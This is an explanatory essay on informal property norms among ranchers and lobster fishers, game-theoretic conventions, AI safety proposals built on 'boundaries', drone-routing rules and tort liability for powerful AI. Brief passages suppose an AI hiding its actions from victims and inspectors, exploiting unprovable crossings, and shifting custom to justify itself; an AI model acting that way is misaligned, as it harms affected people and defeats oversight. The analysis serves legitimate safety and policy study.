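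Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in. That was probably unusual, and due to a recent political fight over closing the range nearby. They knew much less about the rules. Most believed that a cattle owner was never liable in open range and always liable in closed range. Even in open range, owners are liable if they deliberately drive cattle onto a neighbour's land, or if the cattle break through a proper fence. The lawyers, judges and adjusters were worse informed in some ways. They tended to think that owners in closed range were liable only for carelessness, and one lawyer who kept livestock was wrong about which kind of range they lived in.

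These mistakes made little difference, because nearly everyone thought that in either kind of range, owners should keep their animals off other people's land. One rancher compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that another man's wife had cooked. Another insisted on paying for a neighbour's ruined corn, and said he would have felt just as responsible under the other rule.

### Keeping accounts

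When a cow strays, the neighbour usually phones its owner and expects them to fetch it promptly and apologize. People regard the call as a favour, not a complaint. They overlook minor damage, partly because wild deer eat the grass too, and partly because most of them own an animal that will eventually stray. Ranchers sometimes feed a neighbour's cow for months, at a cost of $10 to $100, and almost never ask for the money, even if they know they could claim it.

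Suppose two neighbours each lose $50 of grass a year to the other's cattle, and proving and collecting a claim costs $20. Each is $50 worse off if both overlook the loss, but $70 worse off if both claim, because the payments cancel out and each has still spent $20 on the claim. Overlooking the losses works only if they are roughly equal, so neighbours also keep a mental account of who owes whom across everything they do together, including repairing fences, sharing water and staffing the volunteer fire department.

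One resident, whom Ellickson calls Larry Brennan, lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a large-scale rancher, Frank Ellis (also a pseudonym). Ellis told Brennan to take some hay from his barn, but Brennan declined because he thought he should not have stacked his hay in the open and because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

If an owner lets the account get too far out of balance, neighbours start to gossip. One resident spread the word that a cattleman had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology. If gossip fails, people may drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners said they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot stray cattle, which is a crime in California. Ranchette owners sometimes complained to county officials, but in most years nobody in the county filed a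 private lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

As Coase's story predicted, changing the liability rule did not change how people managed their cattle and fences, but the reason was different. Residents ignored the law, rather than bargaining around it as they do in the story, because finding out what it was and enforcing it cost more than the grass was worth.

### What makes a group close-knit

In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson generalized these findings into the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximize their total welfare. Yngvesson quotes the book's definition in a 1993 review, *Beastly Neighbors*. A group is close-knit if "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" and the information they need to control one another circulates easily. Members must also expect to keep dealing with each other, so that they all have future chances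 to reward or punish one another. Ellickson adds that such a group always has some basic rules, legal or otherwise, that secure its members' basic rights.

The conditions explain why gossip usually worked. Ranching families who had been in the area for generations and planned to stay had strong reason to avoid a reputation for ignoring phone calls about their cows. But the hypothesis concerns the total welfare of the group's members, so a norm can satisfy it even if some members do badly or people outside the group are harmed.

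### Lobster territories in Maine

Unlike the ranchers, who had deeds showing where their land ended, lobster fishers in Maine defend boundaries at sea that no official map showed for most of their history. The anthropologist James Acheson has studied these territories since the 1970s. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, explain that anyone with a state licence may legally set traps, but in practice a fisher also has to be accepted by a "harbour gang", the group of boats that works from a particular harbour. Gangs have as few as eight boats and rarely as many as 50. Each claims a piece of sea, typically less than 100 square miles, and marks it with coves, ledges and buoys.

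Most mainland gangs have what Acheson calls nucleated territories. They defend the water near the harbour fiercely, but their sense of ownership fades with distance. Island gangs more often defend a perimeter, which they know to the yard. This sharper boundary takes more effort to defend, and the gangs that maintain one tend to be smaller and more cohesive.

The penalties for crossing a boundary escalate, as they do in Shasta County. National Fisherman's *Lobstermen's rules* says that a fisher who sets traps in the wrong place, even by accident, may first get a fairly harmless message. If the intruder ignores it, the locals cut the lines between the traps and their buoys, which makes the traps almost impossible to recover. Cutting the lines is illegal, but distance, fog and darkness hide it, and the marine police rarely have enough evidence to intervene, according to The Christian Science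 Monitor's *Backstory*.

Custom does not always protect whoever was there first. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where groups from New Harbor and Round Pond already fished. After years of cutting each other's traps, the groups ended up sharing the area.

### How a stream can settle an argument

The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation of how people can keep to a boundary nobody officially drew. In *Convention* (1969), he described a convention as a regular pattern of behaviour that everyone follows because they expect the others to, even though another pattern would have worked as well. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Having the other person ring back would have worked too,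 but if both had called, both would have found the line busy.

A convention differs somewhat from the norms in Shasta County. *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field, cites Ellickson's point that "norm" can mean either what people normally do or what they should do to avoid punishment. Nobody needed to punish people in Oberlin who broke the convention, because they failed to get through.

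Boundaries are harder to settle than phone calls because both sides want the same thing. Game theorists model this conflict with a game called hawk and dove. Suppose two herders, Ana and Ben, keep meeting at patches of grass, each worth 60. A hawk fights for the patch and a dove gives way. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the grass or suffering an injury valued at −100, so each gets (60 − 100) ÷ 2 = −20 on average. If both give way, they share the grass.

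| | Ben fights | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fights | −20 each | Ana 60, Ben 0 |
| Ana gives way | Ana 0, Ben 60 | 30 each |

Ana should give way if Ben is going to fight, since 0 is better than −20, and fight if he is going to give way, since 60 is better than 30. Ben is in the same position, and neither knows what the other will do. If nothing distinguishes one meeting from another, the only stable outcome is for each to fight 60% of the time. Both then fight in 36% of their meetings, and each gets an average of only 12.

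Now suppose a stream crosses the pasture, and each herder fights on their own side and gives way on the other. If they meet equally often on both sides, each gets 30 on average and nobody is hurt. Neither can do better by being the only one to break the rule. If Ben fights on Ana's side, he gets −20 instead of 0, and if he gives way on his own side, he gets 0 or 30 instead of 60, depending on what Ana does. The stream has nothing to do with who deserves the grass. A rule that the first to arrive keeps the patch would work equally well, as long as both agree about who came first.

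This is a convention in a slightly looser sense than Lewis's. Lewis required everyone to prefer that the others conform too, but when Ben gives way on Ana's side, he would be happier if she broke the convention and gave way as well.

The rule can also be stable and very unfair. If 90% of the meetings are on Ana's side, she averages 54 and Ben averages 6, which is half of what he would get without any rule. He still cannot do better by crossing the stream while Ana keeps to the rule. Together they get 60, as they did when the stream divided the meetings equally, so total welfare alone does not distinguish the two arrangements.

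Herders stop following the rule if the grass becomes valuable enough. If it is worth 120, each herder gains an average of 10 by fighting and nothing by giving way, so they no longer treat the stream as a boundary. The fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay may have made a similar calculation about the outer bay.

### How clear do the edges have to be?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles that these communities seemed to follow. The first was clearly defined boundaries, both for the resource itself and for the group entitled to use it.

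*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles on 77 cases from later research. The table gives the counts for the two kinds of boundary and two other principles relevant to the disputes in this section. The totals differ because many case studies did not cover every principle.

| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
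|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear edges to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| A government that lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |

Knowing who belongs to a group seems to matter more than knowing exactly where its territory ends. That fits the mainland harbours in Maine, where each gang knows its members but its territory fades out at sea. The numbers are not proof that clear membership causes success, since a group that is already failing may lose control over who joins in.

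Some critics think Ostrom's first principle is too rigid. Cox and colleagues cite research on herders in the Sahel, whose territories overlap and who negotiate access as needed. Brewer (2012), in *Don't Fence Me In*, argues that flexible, negotiated boundaries also served Maine's lobster fishery for decades, and that boat captains used the later move to formal lines to take control from crew, neighbours and family. In 1995 the state divided the coast into seven zones with legal boundaries. Fishers near some of the lines quarrelled over how many traps they could set on the other side, and the state eventually created buffer zones where fishers from both sides could fish.

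### Who is left out

On Matinicus, an island about 20 miles off the Maine coast, even fishers with a state licence for the surrounding zone are not welcome unless they live there. Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict* reports that old island families pass their fishing territories on to their children. In 2009 a man was shot in a dispute over territory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobster dispute turns violent on Maine island* (2009). Keeping outsiders away does not contradict Ellickson's hypothesis, which concerns only the welfare of members, but it shows that a norm can be good for a group without being good for everyone it affects. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, states the hypothesis so that it applies only to well-informed people with similar resources whose cooperation does not harm anyone else.

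Norms can also fail the group's own members. When one lobster fisher sets more traps, the others do the same, until everyone is working harder for fewer lobsters per trap. Many fishers wanted a trap limit from the 1950s onwards, but they disagreed about the number, and bills failed in 17 successive legislatures. In the 1970s four island gangs set their own limits. The other gangs, which were larger or less cohesive, did not. After the 1995 law let each zone vote on a limit, all seven adopted one within three years. This is fairly good evidence that the hypothesis holds in small, close-knit groups, and a reason not to rely on it elsewhere.

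*Capturing the Commons*, a study of how the lobster territories have changed, is more sceptical, concluding that boundaries move because people are fighting over lobsters, with conservation a secondary concern, and that the parties "artfully constructed" traditional boundaries that gave them more of the best seabed. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's book, criticises Ellickson for not explaining why norms should tend to be efficient, and suggests that societies with better norms may displace the others. Waring and Acheson make a similar argument about harbour gangs, though they found no direct evidence that gangs copied each other's tactics.

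Later scholars have also questioned the conclusions about Shasta County, but they seem to have relied on Ellickson's own material or on history rather than new interviews there. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, Karsten examined disputes over stray animals in lands that British settlers colonized between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. He judged Coase's and Ellickson's models flawed, and noted that both assume rational economic actors.

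Yngvesson, an anthropologist, used the book's evidence to argue that the county was not close-knit. The ranchers had known local officials for years and supported one another in political fights. The ranchette owners had few allies and little influence over how the ranchers managed their cattle. She also thought that law and neighbourliness were too entangled to separate. *Order without Lawyers*, another review, places the neighbours' bargaining "in the foothills of law's High Sierra".

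Frank Ellis's case supports both objections. His cattle roamed over his neighbours' land. He did not care what they said about him, and their complaints to the cattlemen's association had no effect either. A ranchette owner, Doug Heinz, sued him for $750 and eventually received $400 from Ellis's insurer. Heinz also petitioned the county to close the range. The supervisors refused in February 1982, but by then one of them had threatened to support the closure unless Ellis built three miles of fence along a road, and Ellis had built it, at a cost of perhaps $10,000. The neighbours may have ignored trespass law, but the threat of changing it was one of the few things that made Ellis act.

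Ellickson reasonably regarded people like Ellis and Heinz as exceptions who had never absorbed the local norms. Yngvesson's criticism does not refute Ellickson's finding that most residents settled their disputes without using the trespass rules. But informal pressure works badly on someone who has no future in the area. Ellis's banks were already seizing his cattle at the time of the hearing, and when he left the county that May, he had his workers tear down the fence.

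## Could property law tell a boundary-respecting AI what counts as a crossing?

Ana and Ben could use the stream as a boundary because both could see it. Some AI safety researchers hope that machines could learn to recognize people's boundaries too, and that an AI that stayed outside them would be reasonably safe even if nobody had taught it the rest of human morality. Andrew Critch, one of these researchers, began a series of essays on the idea in 2022. Chris Lakin, who has collected much of the later work, quotes Critch's examples in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* (2023), including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border.

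David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, includes boundaries in a larger safety plan. His hypothesis, quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), is that people could write down a set of features of the future and very probably prevent an existential catastrophe by keeping all of them near zero. He expects many of these features to be boundary violations. He aims only for basic safety. An AI that protected the boundary of the body would try to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the body.

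### Crossing as a flow of information

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world at each moment into four parts. For a person, *V* is the inside of the body and mind. *P* is the passive part of the boundary, such as the eyes and ears, which the outside world mostly controls. *A* is the active part, such as the voice and hands, which the person mostly controls, and *E* is everything else. Infiltration is the mutual information I(*V*′, *A*′; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*), where the primes mark the next moment. It measures, in bits, how much an observer who already knows the current state of the person and the boundary would learn about what the person will be and do next by also observing the outside world. If infiltration is zero, the outside world affects the person only through the passive boundary.

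Critch also allows for crossings that respect the other side. For example, two single-celled paramecia can open up to exchange DNA without either overriding the other's way of deciding.

Under this definition, a neighbour's porch light is not infiltration, because it comes in through the eyes. The noise of the punch press in Lodi is not infiltration either, although it kept the retirees next door awake. Dalrymple gave a somewhat different test in the discussion of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). The test uses a model of a person as someone who takes in information through the senses and then decides what to do. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the model's predictions worse than they would otherwise have been.

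He applied the test to a list of cases. Distracting someone by talking probably doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound does if it damages the body or goes beyond what the senses normally handle. Enclosing an occupied house in concrete probably pierces one, because one assumption of the model is that people can walk to the next street. Destroying someone's food supply almost surely doesn't, so he would add separate requirements for things like food and clean water. He was unsure about manipulative advertising, which he called a weak point of the concept.

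Some of these answers are close to what courts have said. California's judges also refuse to treat noise as an entry unless it does physical damage. "Normally" serves the same purpose in Dalrymple's test as "common and ordinary use" did in the Tate case, and has the same drawback for anything new. The sound of delivery drones may be outside the normal range now and well inside it in ten years without getting any quieter.

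### Every action leaks

Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, defines a boundary violation as infiltration but concedes that real boundaries always leak, as when viruses drift in through the air. He adds that people work to keep the leaks small.

An AI could not avoid causing leaks either. Anything that moves pushes air, gives off heat and slightly changes the pull of gravity nearby, and some of this reaches other people without passing through their senses. Suppose a coin toss next door nudges some process in a sleeper's body so faintly that it matches the coin 51% of the time instead of 50%. The infiltration is about 0.0003 bits. An AI that had to keep infiltration at exactly zero could not do anything. Critch therefore requires only approximate separation, and Dalrymple only wants his features to be near zero, so somebody has to set a threshold.

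Smoke and light pose the same problem, but here the crossing is measured in bits. Bits are an awkward unit because a poisonous particle need not carry more information than a harmless one, and a smelter that always emits the same amount of lead counts as zero bits, since a constant carries no information. Dalrymple's version handles the smelter better because it compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Justice O'Connell's energy test in *Martin* had a similar weakness to bits.

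Critch also leaves open how to combine readings over time, and mentions both averaging them and taking the worst. In a year of hourly readings, a single intrusion of 100 units averages about 0.01, while a constant hum of 0.02 averages 0.02. The hum is therefore worse by the average, but the single intrusion is far worse by the maximum. Trespass law is closer to using the maximum, since one entry is enough, and nuisance law is closer to using the average. Courts have kept both, probably because people mind both kinds of intrusion.

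A threshold for each machine also misses harm that adds up across machines. One commenter on Lakin's essay imagined a billion AIs that each release a small amount of toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. Another thought that any definition would either leave easy ways to hurt people without crossing anything, or count so much of ordinary life as a crossing that it would have to rely entirely on implied consent to permit it.

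### Found or chosen?

Critch says that by a boundary he means more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm. He treats boundaries as more basic than preferences, and thinks they come closer to describing how the world is really divided. This is plausible for skin but less so for the fence around a yard, because a fence and a property line are different things. The homeowner whose fence stood two metres inside the neighbour's land had a working physical barrier in the wrong place. An AI that looked for causal separation would find the fence but miss the legal boundary, which crossed ordinary lawn.

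A commenter on Lakin and Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) made much the same point about Dalrymple's aims. One might expect a body to have a single intuitive boundary, but for property or a town's territory people have to choose among several, and their choices vary widely with culture, local law and custom. The commenter thought admitting this would let developers build systems that match the boundaries the law already protects. But even bodies raise questions of degree. The commenter asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, from the carbon dioxide in a breath to a little alcohol to a lot, and could not think of one convincing rule.

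Lakin is more hopeful about property and thinks it may be possible to formalize physical property rights and enforce them as boundaries. When commenters pressed him with examples, he said it depended on how far the boundaries extended and how much of the law they included.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) draws on political liberalism to describe a world divided into spheres that belong to different people, with literal property as a paradigm example. In his thought experiment, a law-abiding group of people want only to fill their own houses and warehouses with paperclips. A liberal may find this wasteful but leaves them alone, since what they do with their own things is their business. Carlsmith wants people and AIs with different values to treat one another in this spirit. He admits that any sophisticated ethics of boundaries involves "a ton of extremely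 gnarly and ambiguous stuff", such as when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and how taxation fits in.

### What the law would add

Judges have been working on these details for centuries. Their answers are untidy, but they cover several things that the formal definitions leave out.

Property law forbids some crossings outright and judges others by how serious they are. Nobody may haul a mobile home across the Jacques' field without permission, even if the trip does no harm, but a court considers how bad a neighbour's smoke is before it intervenes. A single threshold for infiltration would have to treat both cases alike, so one low enough to protect the field would also ban most chimneys.

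The law also has a developed idea of consent, which Dalrymple recognizes is needed. An overzealous protector of boundaries, he points out, would stop a surgeon's knife even when the patient had agreed to the operation. He hopes that what he calls boundary protocols will deal with this, but does not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Courts already have rules about who can give permission, what it covers and when it ends. These rules do not settle everything. Amazon objected when Perplexity's users let the Assistant into their Amazon accounts.

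Emergencies are harder for the formal approach. A commenter on Lakin's compilation objected that intruding on someone is sometimes the right thing to do, such as killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin replied that such cases might need a rule to minimize total violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the case of the ship tied up through a storm, suggests another possibility. The dock's owner could still claim for the damage even though the crossing was justified, and nobody had to add up violations on each side.

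Finally, the law has courts to decide new cases. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's reward function to a contract. Economists have long known that contracts leave out most possible events, because nobody can foresee them all or afford to write them all down. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that someone has put in its path. A human worker would go round the vase, even though the employment contract does not mention vases, because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should not expect to write a complete specification, and should try to build machines that can fill the gaps from the same outside sources people use.

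Oregon's judges had no rule for invisible fluoride until the Martins sued, and no earlier decision contained the figure of 365 feet. A court fills such a gap only after someone brings a case, but an AI has to act before that.

### A thousand drones

Suppose an AI plans routes for a thousand delivery drones in an American suburb. Each makes ten round trips a day, so the fleet makes 20,000 one-way flights. The customers have agreed to flights over their own land, and nobody has asked the other households. The company could give the AI any of four instructions:

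- Never enter the space above a plot without consent, at any height.
- Stay at least 200 feet above any plot whose occupier has not consented.
- Do no measurable harm.
- Do nothing that a court would hold to be wrongful.

The table shows how they treat four flights.

| Flight | No entry | 200-foot floor | No measurable harm | Predicted ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet pass at 30 feet over a garden whose owner has refused | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the state |
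| 5,000 passes a day over one house at 201 feet | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the AI judges each pass separately | Probably forbidden |
| Hovering above the street to film a bedroom | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nobody notices | Probably forbidden |
| Emergency landing on a lawn to avoid hitting a cyclist | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the lawn is undamaged | Allowed, but the company pays for damage |

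The first instruction would nearly ground the fleet. A straight three-kilometre route might cross 150 plots. If each household independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 150 agree is only 22%. The drones would mostly have to follow the streets, which would concentrate the noise on the people living along them.

With a fixed minimum height, the AI can plan routes easily and a householder with the right equipment can check them. But an AI that looks for the shortest routes will send many drones along the same line at 201 feet. If a quarter of the flights pass over one house near the hub, that house gets 5,000 a day, or about six a minute over 14 hours. Under Justice Douglas's test, flights had to be both low and frequent to count as a taking, but a minimum height does nothing to limit their frequency.

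The third instruction fails because its result depends on what the AI counts as measurable harm. If the sound of one pass outside a bedroom averages 20 decibels over the day, nobody would notice it, but a thousand such passes average 50 decibels, which could well bother people in a quiet suburb. An AI that asks whether each extra flight does measurable harm may approve all thousand. If it treats any detectable sound as harm, it will reject every flight, because a good enough microphone could detect each one. It could also ignore an owner's refusal of permission, as Steenberg did, whenever the crossing left no trace.

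The fourth instruction gives the most sensible answers in the table, but its wording needs care. The Briggs family lost largely because they could not prove what had happened underground. An AI that predicts real rulings could learn that a crossing is safe when nobody can prove it. It should instead predict what a court would decide if the judges knew everything the AI knows. Small probabilities also add up. An AI might accept any route on which each household has less than a 5% chance of being in the right. If 2,000 households each have a 4% chance, it should expect to wrong 80 of them.

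A sensible company would probably combine these instructions. It could set a minimum altitude, cap the number of passes over any one house, and use predicted rulings for filming, emergencies and other cases the fixed limits don't cover. Property law works in roughly this way, and the combination would make the fleet less dependent on accurate predictions.

### Can a language model predict the ruling?

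The best models now do well on criminal cases. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them, supplying the evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents. Lawyers had written three judgments for each case: the court's own decision, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 120 of the 128 cases, and seven of its eight misses applied the statute too rigidly. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, came closest to the court's decision in only 55% of cases, and about two thirds of its misses relied on unsupported grounds. Some models may have been trained on reports of these cases, since courts had already decided them, although the researchers changed the names of the people involved.

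Models also tend to follow written law more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. Unlike the human judges, the model followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy for the defendant. Posner has since given models a choice-of-law problem like the one in Spamann and Klerman's study. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent. Posner had reservations about this result, because law students also apply rules rigidly and he thinks few people would want them as judges.

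A model that applies rules strictly is worse at predicting judges who bend them, but strictness may be a good quality in a program that plans drone routes, because drones should stay away from a house whether or not the householder is likeable. Strictness helps only where there is a clear rule to apply, though, and much of nuisance law depends on what is reasonable.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and about 250 people. One question asked how many loud events a year were reasonable at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood. The models' answers were much closer together than people's, though not systematically higher or lower. The typical distance from the median was two events for the models and five for the people. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home,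 nearly every model answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule. An AI with this habit might treat the acceptable number of flights as settled when a jury could easily disagree about it.

The models' answers also favoured governments and, less clearly, companies. The median person thought a company found liable for pollution had a 50% chance of polluting again, while the median model answer was 30%. If models lean the same way about noise, a delivery company's AI would judge its owner too leniently. The experiment was a fairly crude test, since it asked for a number without any reasoning, and its newest models date from 2025.

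*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated a study in which people judged whether someone had been negligent. On a 21-point scale, people judged the failure to take a precaution about 5 points more harshly when 90% of others took it than when only 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap or expensive made a difference of only about 1 point, which could have been chance. In 5,529 answers from seven models, custom also mattered more than cost, but both effects were larger than in people. When the models played assigned characters, the differences were 9.7 points for custom and 4.4 for cost.

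Deferring too much to custom is a particular problem for an AI that controls a large fleet. If it controls most of the drones in a city, its own behavior largely determines what is customary. It could start by flying them a little lower than people like, and later judge the practice reasonable because it had become common.

Models will also have to apply fixed limits to cases the drafters did not foresee. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of an apartment owner who bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule without defeating its purpose, and people consider both when judging such cases. Here too, one model's answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people. A silent drone with no camera at 190 feet raises a similar question.

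None of these experiments had a model rule on a drone flight, and courts have decided few such cases for it to learn from. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that an AI judge is undesirable in principle because even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. The argument has less force against an AI that is only choosing a route, because the householder can still sue the company before a human judge. But it is a reason to distrust predictions about new kinds of crossing, where old correlations are least likely to hold.

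### Whose boundaries?

Even a perfect prediction would depend on where the drone was. The same dust can be a trespass in Oregon and only a nuisance in Michigan, and Nevada's rule about flights below 250 feet applies only in Nevada. An AI that follows local law will treat two similar families differently because of where they live. If it applies the strictest rule everywhere, one state in effect makes law for the others. A drone can adjust to local rules, as a driver does to local speed limits, but this is much harder for a system that acts in hundreds of places at once or whose emissions drift across borders.

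Property lawyers also disagree somewhat about how much the edges of a plot should matter. According to Jotwell's summary of *Property Beyond Exclusion*, Fennell argues that physical boundaries are becoming a less effective and more costly basis for property rights. If she is right, AI designers who copy property lines would be adopting the part of property law that is becoming less useful.

A more serious objection is that trespass and private nuisance protect only people who possess land. They don't protect someone sleeping in a park, or birds, whereas Dalrymple wants to protect all humans and, to some degree, animals and plants. Designers could borrow from other parts of the law, such as battery, which protects a person's body wherever they are. That would help protect people who have no land, but it wouldn't address harm that crosses no boundary. For example, a hotel in Miami Beach could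 lawfully shade its neighbour's pool, and a gas company may keep whatever flows into its well from under the land next door.

Lakin pointed out that the food sources people depend on usually belong to a farmer, so destroying them would violate the farmer's property rights and not the eaters'. An AI that bought every farm in a region at a fair price and stopped growing food would not violate even the farmers' rights. Carlsmith accepts a version of this problem. In his thought experiment, the people who like paperclips gradually acquire most of the world's resources without breaking a law or a promise. He thinks turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, even if everyone else kept a large and secure backyard.

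## Could judgment after the fact govern an AI far more capable than people?

If a delivery company's AI misjudges how many flights a neighbourhood will put up with, the neighbours can sue, and the ruling will give other operators a rough idea of the limit. Property law has filled most of its gaps this way. Courts ruled on the low bombers and the drifting fluoride only after farmers had lost their chickens and cattle, which was tolerable because money could more or less make up for the loss. It is much less clear that ruling after the harm would work with an AI far better than people at planning, persuading and hiding what it had done.

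After-the-fact adjudication depends on at least five things:

- Money or a court order can repair the harm. The Causbys' chickens had a price.
- Someone can detect the crossing. F. P. Lee needed a court-ordered survey to prove that tourists were walking through his part of the Great Onyx Cave.
- The victim can identify the wrongdoer. This is easy with one smelter upwind and hard with several. AI agents add a difficulty of their own, since the judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity held that the shopper, not the company, had accessed the site.
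- The wrongdoer has enough money to pay and would rather keep it.
- Things change slowly enough for a ruling to matter when it arrives. The flights over the Causbys' farm began in 1942, and the final judgment came in 1948. In six years, a fleet of drones making 20,000 flights a day would make about 44 million.

### Lawsuits or regulation?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety regulation, in which an authority sets requirements in advance. He found that the choice depends on whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise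 only when someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator also has to check people who never hurt anyone.

Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these factors, since it leaves typical torts mainly to the courts and directly restricts serious hazards to health and the environment. With a very capable AI, the factors conflict. The AI would have far more information about its own actions than any regulator, which favours lawsuits. But it could do more harm than anyone could pay for, and it might be hard to catch, which favours regulation.

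In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because each makes up for some of the other's failings. Combining them helps less here, because an AI that can hide its actions from its victims can probably hide them from inspectors too.

### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who cannot pay a court's award in full is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such people take too little care and do too many dangerous things. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

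*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes two ways deterrence can weaken. There may be a cap on what a wrongdoer can pay, or the wrongdoer may expect to pay proportionally less because it might escape a lawsuit altogether. The remedy for the second problem, as for undetected fracturing, is Shavell's formula, which sets damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability.

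Suppose an AI's crossing does harm of 100, and the victim has a 10% chance of catching it. To deter such crossings fully, damages must be 1,000. But if the AI, or the company that answers for it, has only 300 in assets, its expected payment is at most 30. Any crossing worth more than 30 to it is profitable, including those worth between 30 and 100, which do more harm than good.

| Chance of detection | Damages needed for full deterrence | Most that a defendant with 300 can expect to pay |
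|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 60 |
| One in three | 300 | 100 |

Better detection can therefore solve the problem without making the defendant any richer, but greater wealth does not help if the chance of detection falls in proportion. If an AI becomes ten times as wealthy but ten times as hard to catch, with assets of 3,000 and a 1% chance of detection, the most it can expect to pay is still 30.

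Shavell also found that the judgment-proof problem is less serious when a defendant is liable only for carelessness. Suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000, the defendant again has 300, and victims always sue. A precaution that costs 20 would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%, which prevents an average of 40 in harm, so it is worth taking. If the defendant has to pay for every accident, it expects to pay 30 in damages without the precaution. With the precaution, it expects to pay 38, made up of 18 in damages and the 20, so it won't take the precaution. If it owes nothing as long as it takes proper care, it will spend the 20 to avoid the expected 30 in damages.

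This is a point against strict liability for AI, but a court needs more information to apply a carelessness test. Under strict liability, a judge needs to observe only the harm. To decide whether an AI was careless, the judge has to know which precautions it should have taken and which it took, and both are hard to establish when the AI understands the task better than any expert witness. A carelessness test also does nothing to discourage a company from running a dangerous system very often, as long as the company runs it very carefully.

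### Making companies pay for near misses

Someone harmed by an AI can sue the company that built it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares the most advanced AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do such abnormally dangerous things are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to prevent harm even if it does not deter the AI itself, and that is enough as long as the company can contain the AI.

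But ordinary compensation would not be enough. In the same article in Noema magazine, Weil imagines an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which nobody could compensate the victims.

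He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller incidents that come from the same underlying risk and that a company can pay for. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

For example, suppose that each year a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1 million in harm and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that causes 5 in harm. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100 a year. To make the developer expect to pay that much, a court would have to add punitive damages of 10,000 to the 5 it awards for the near miss.

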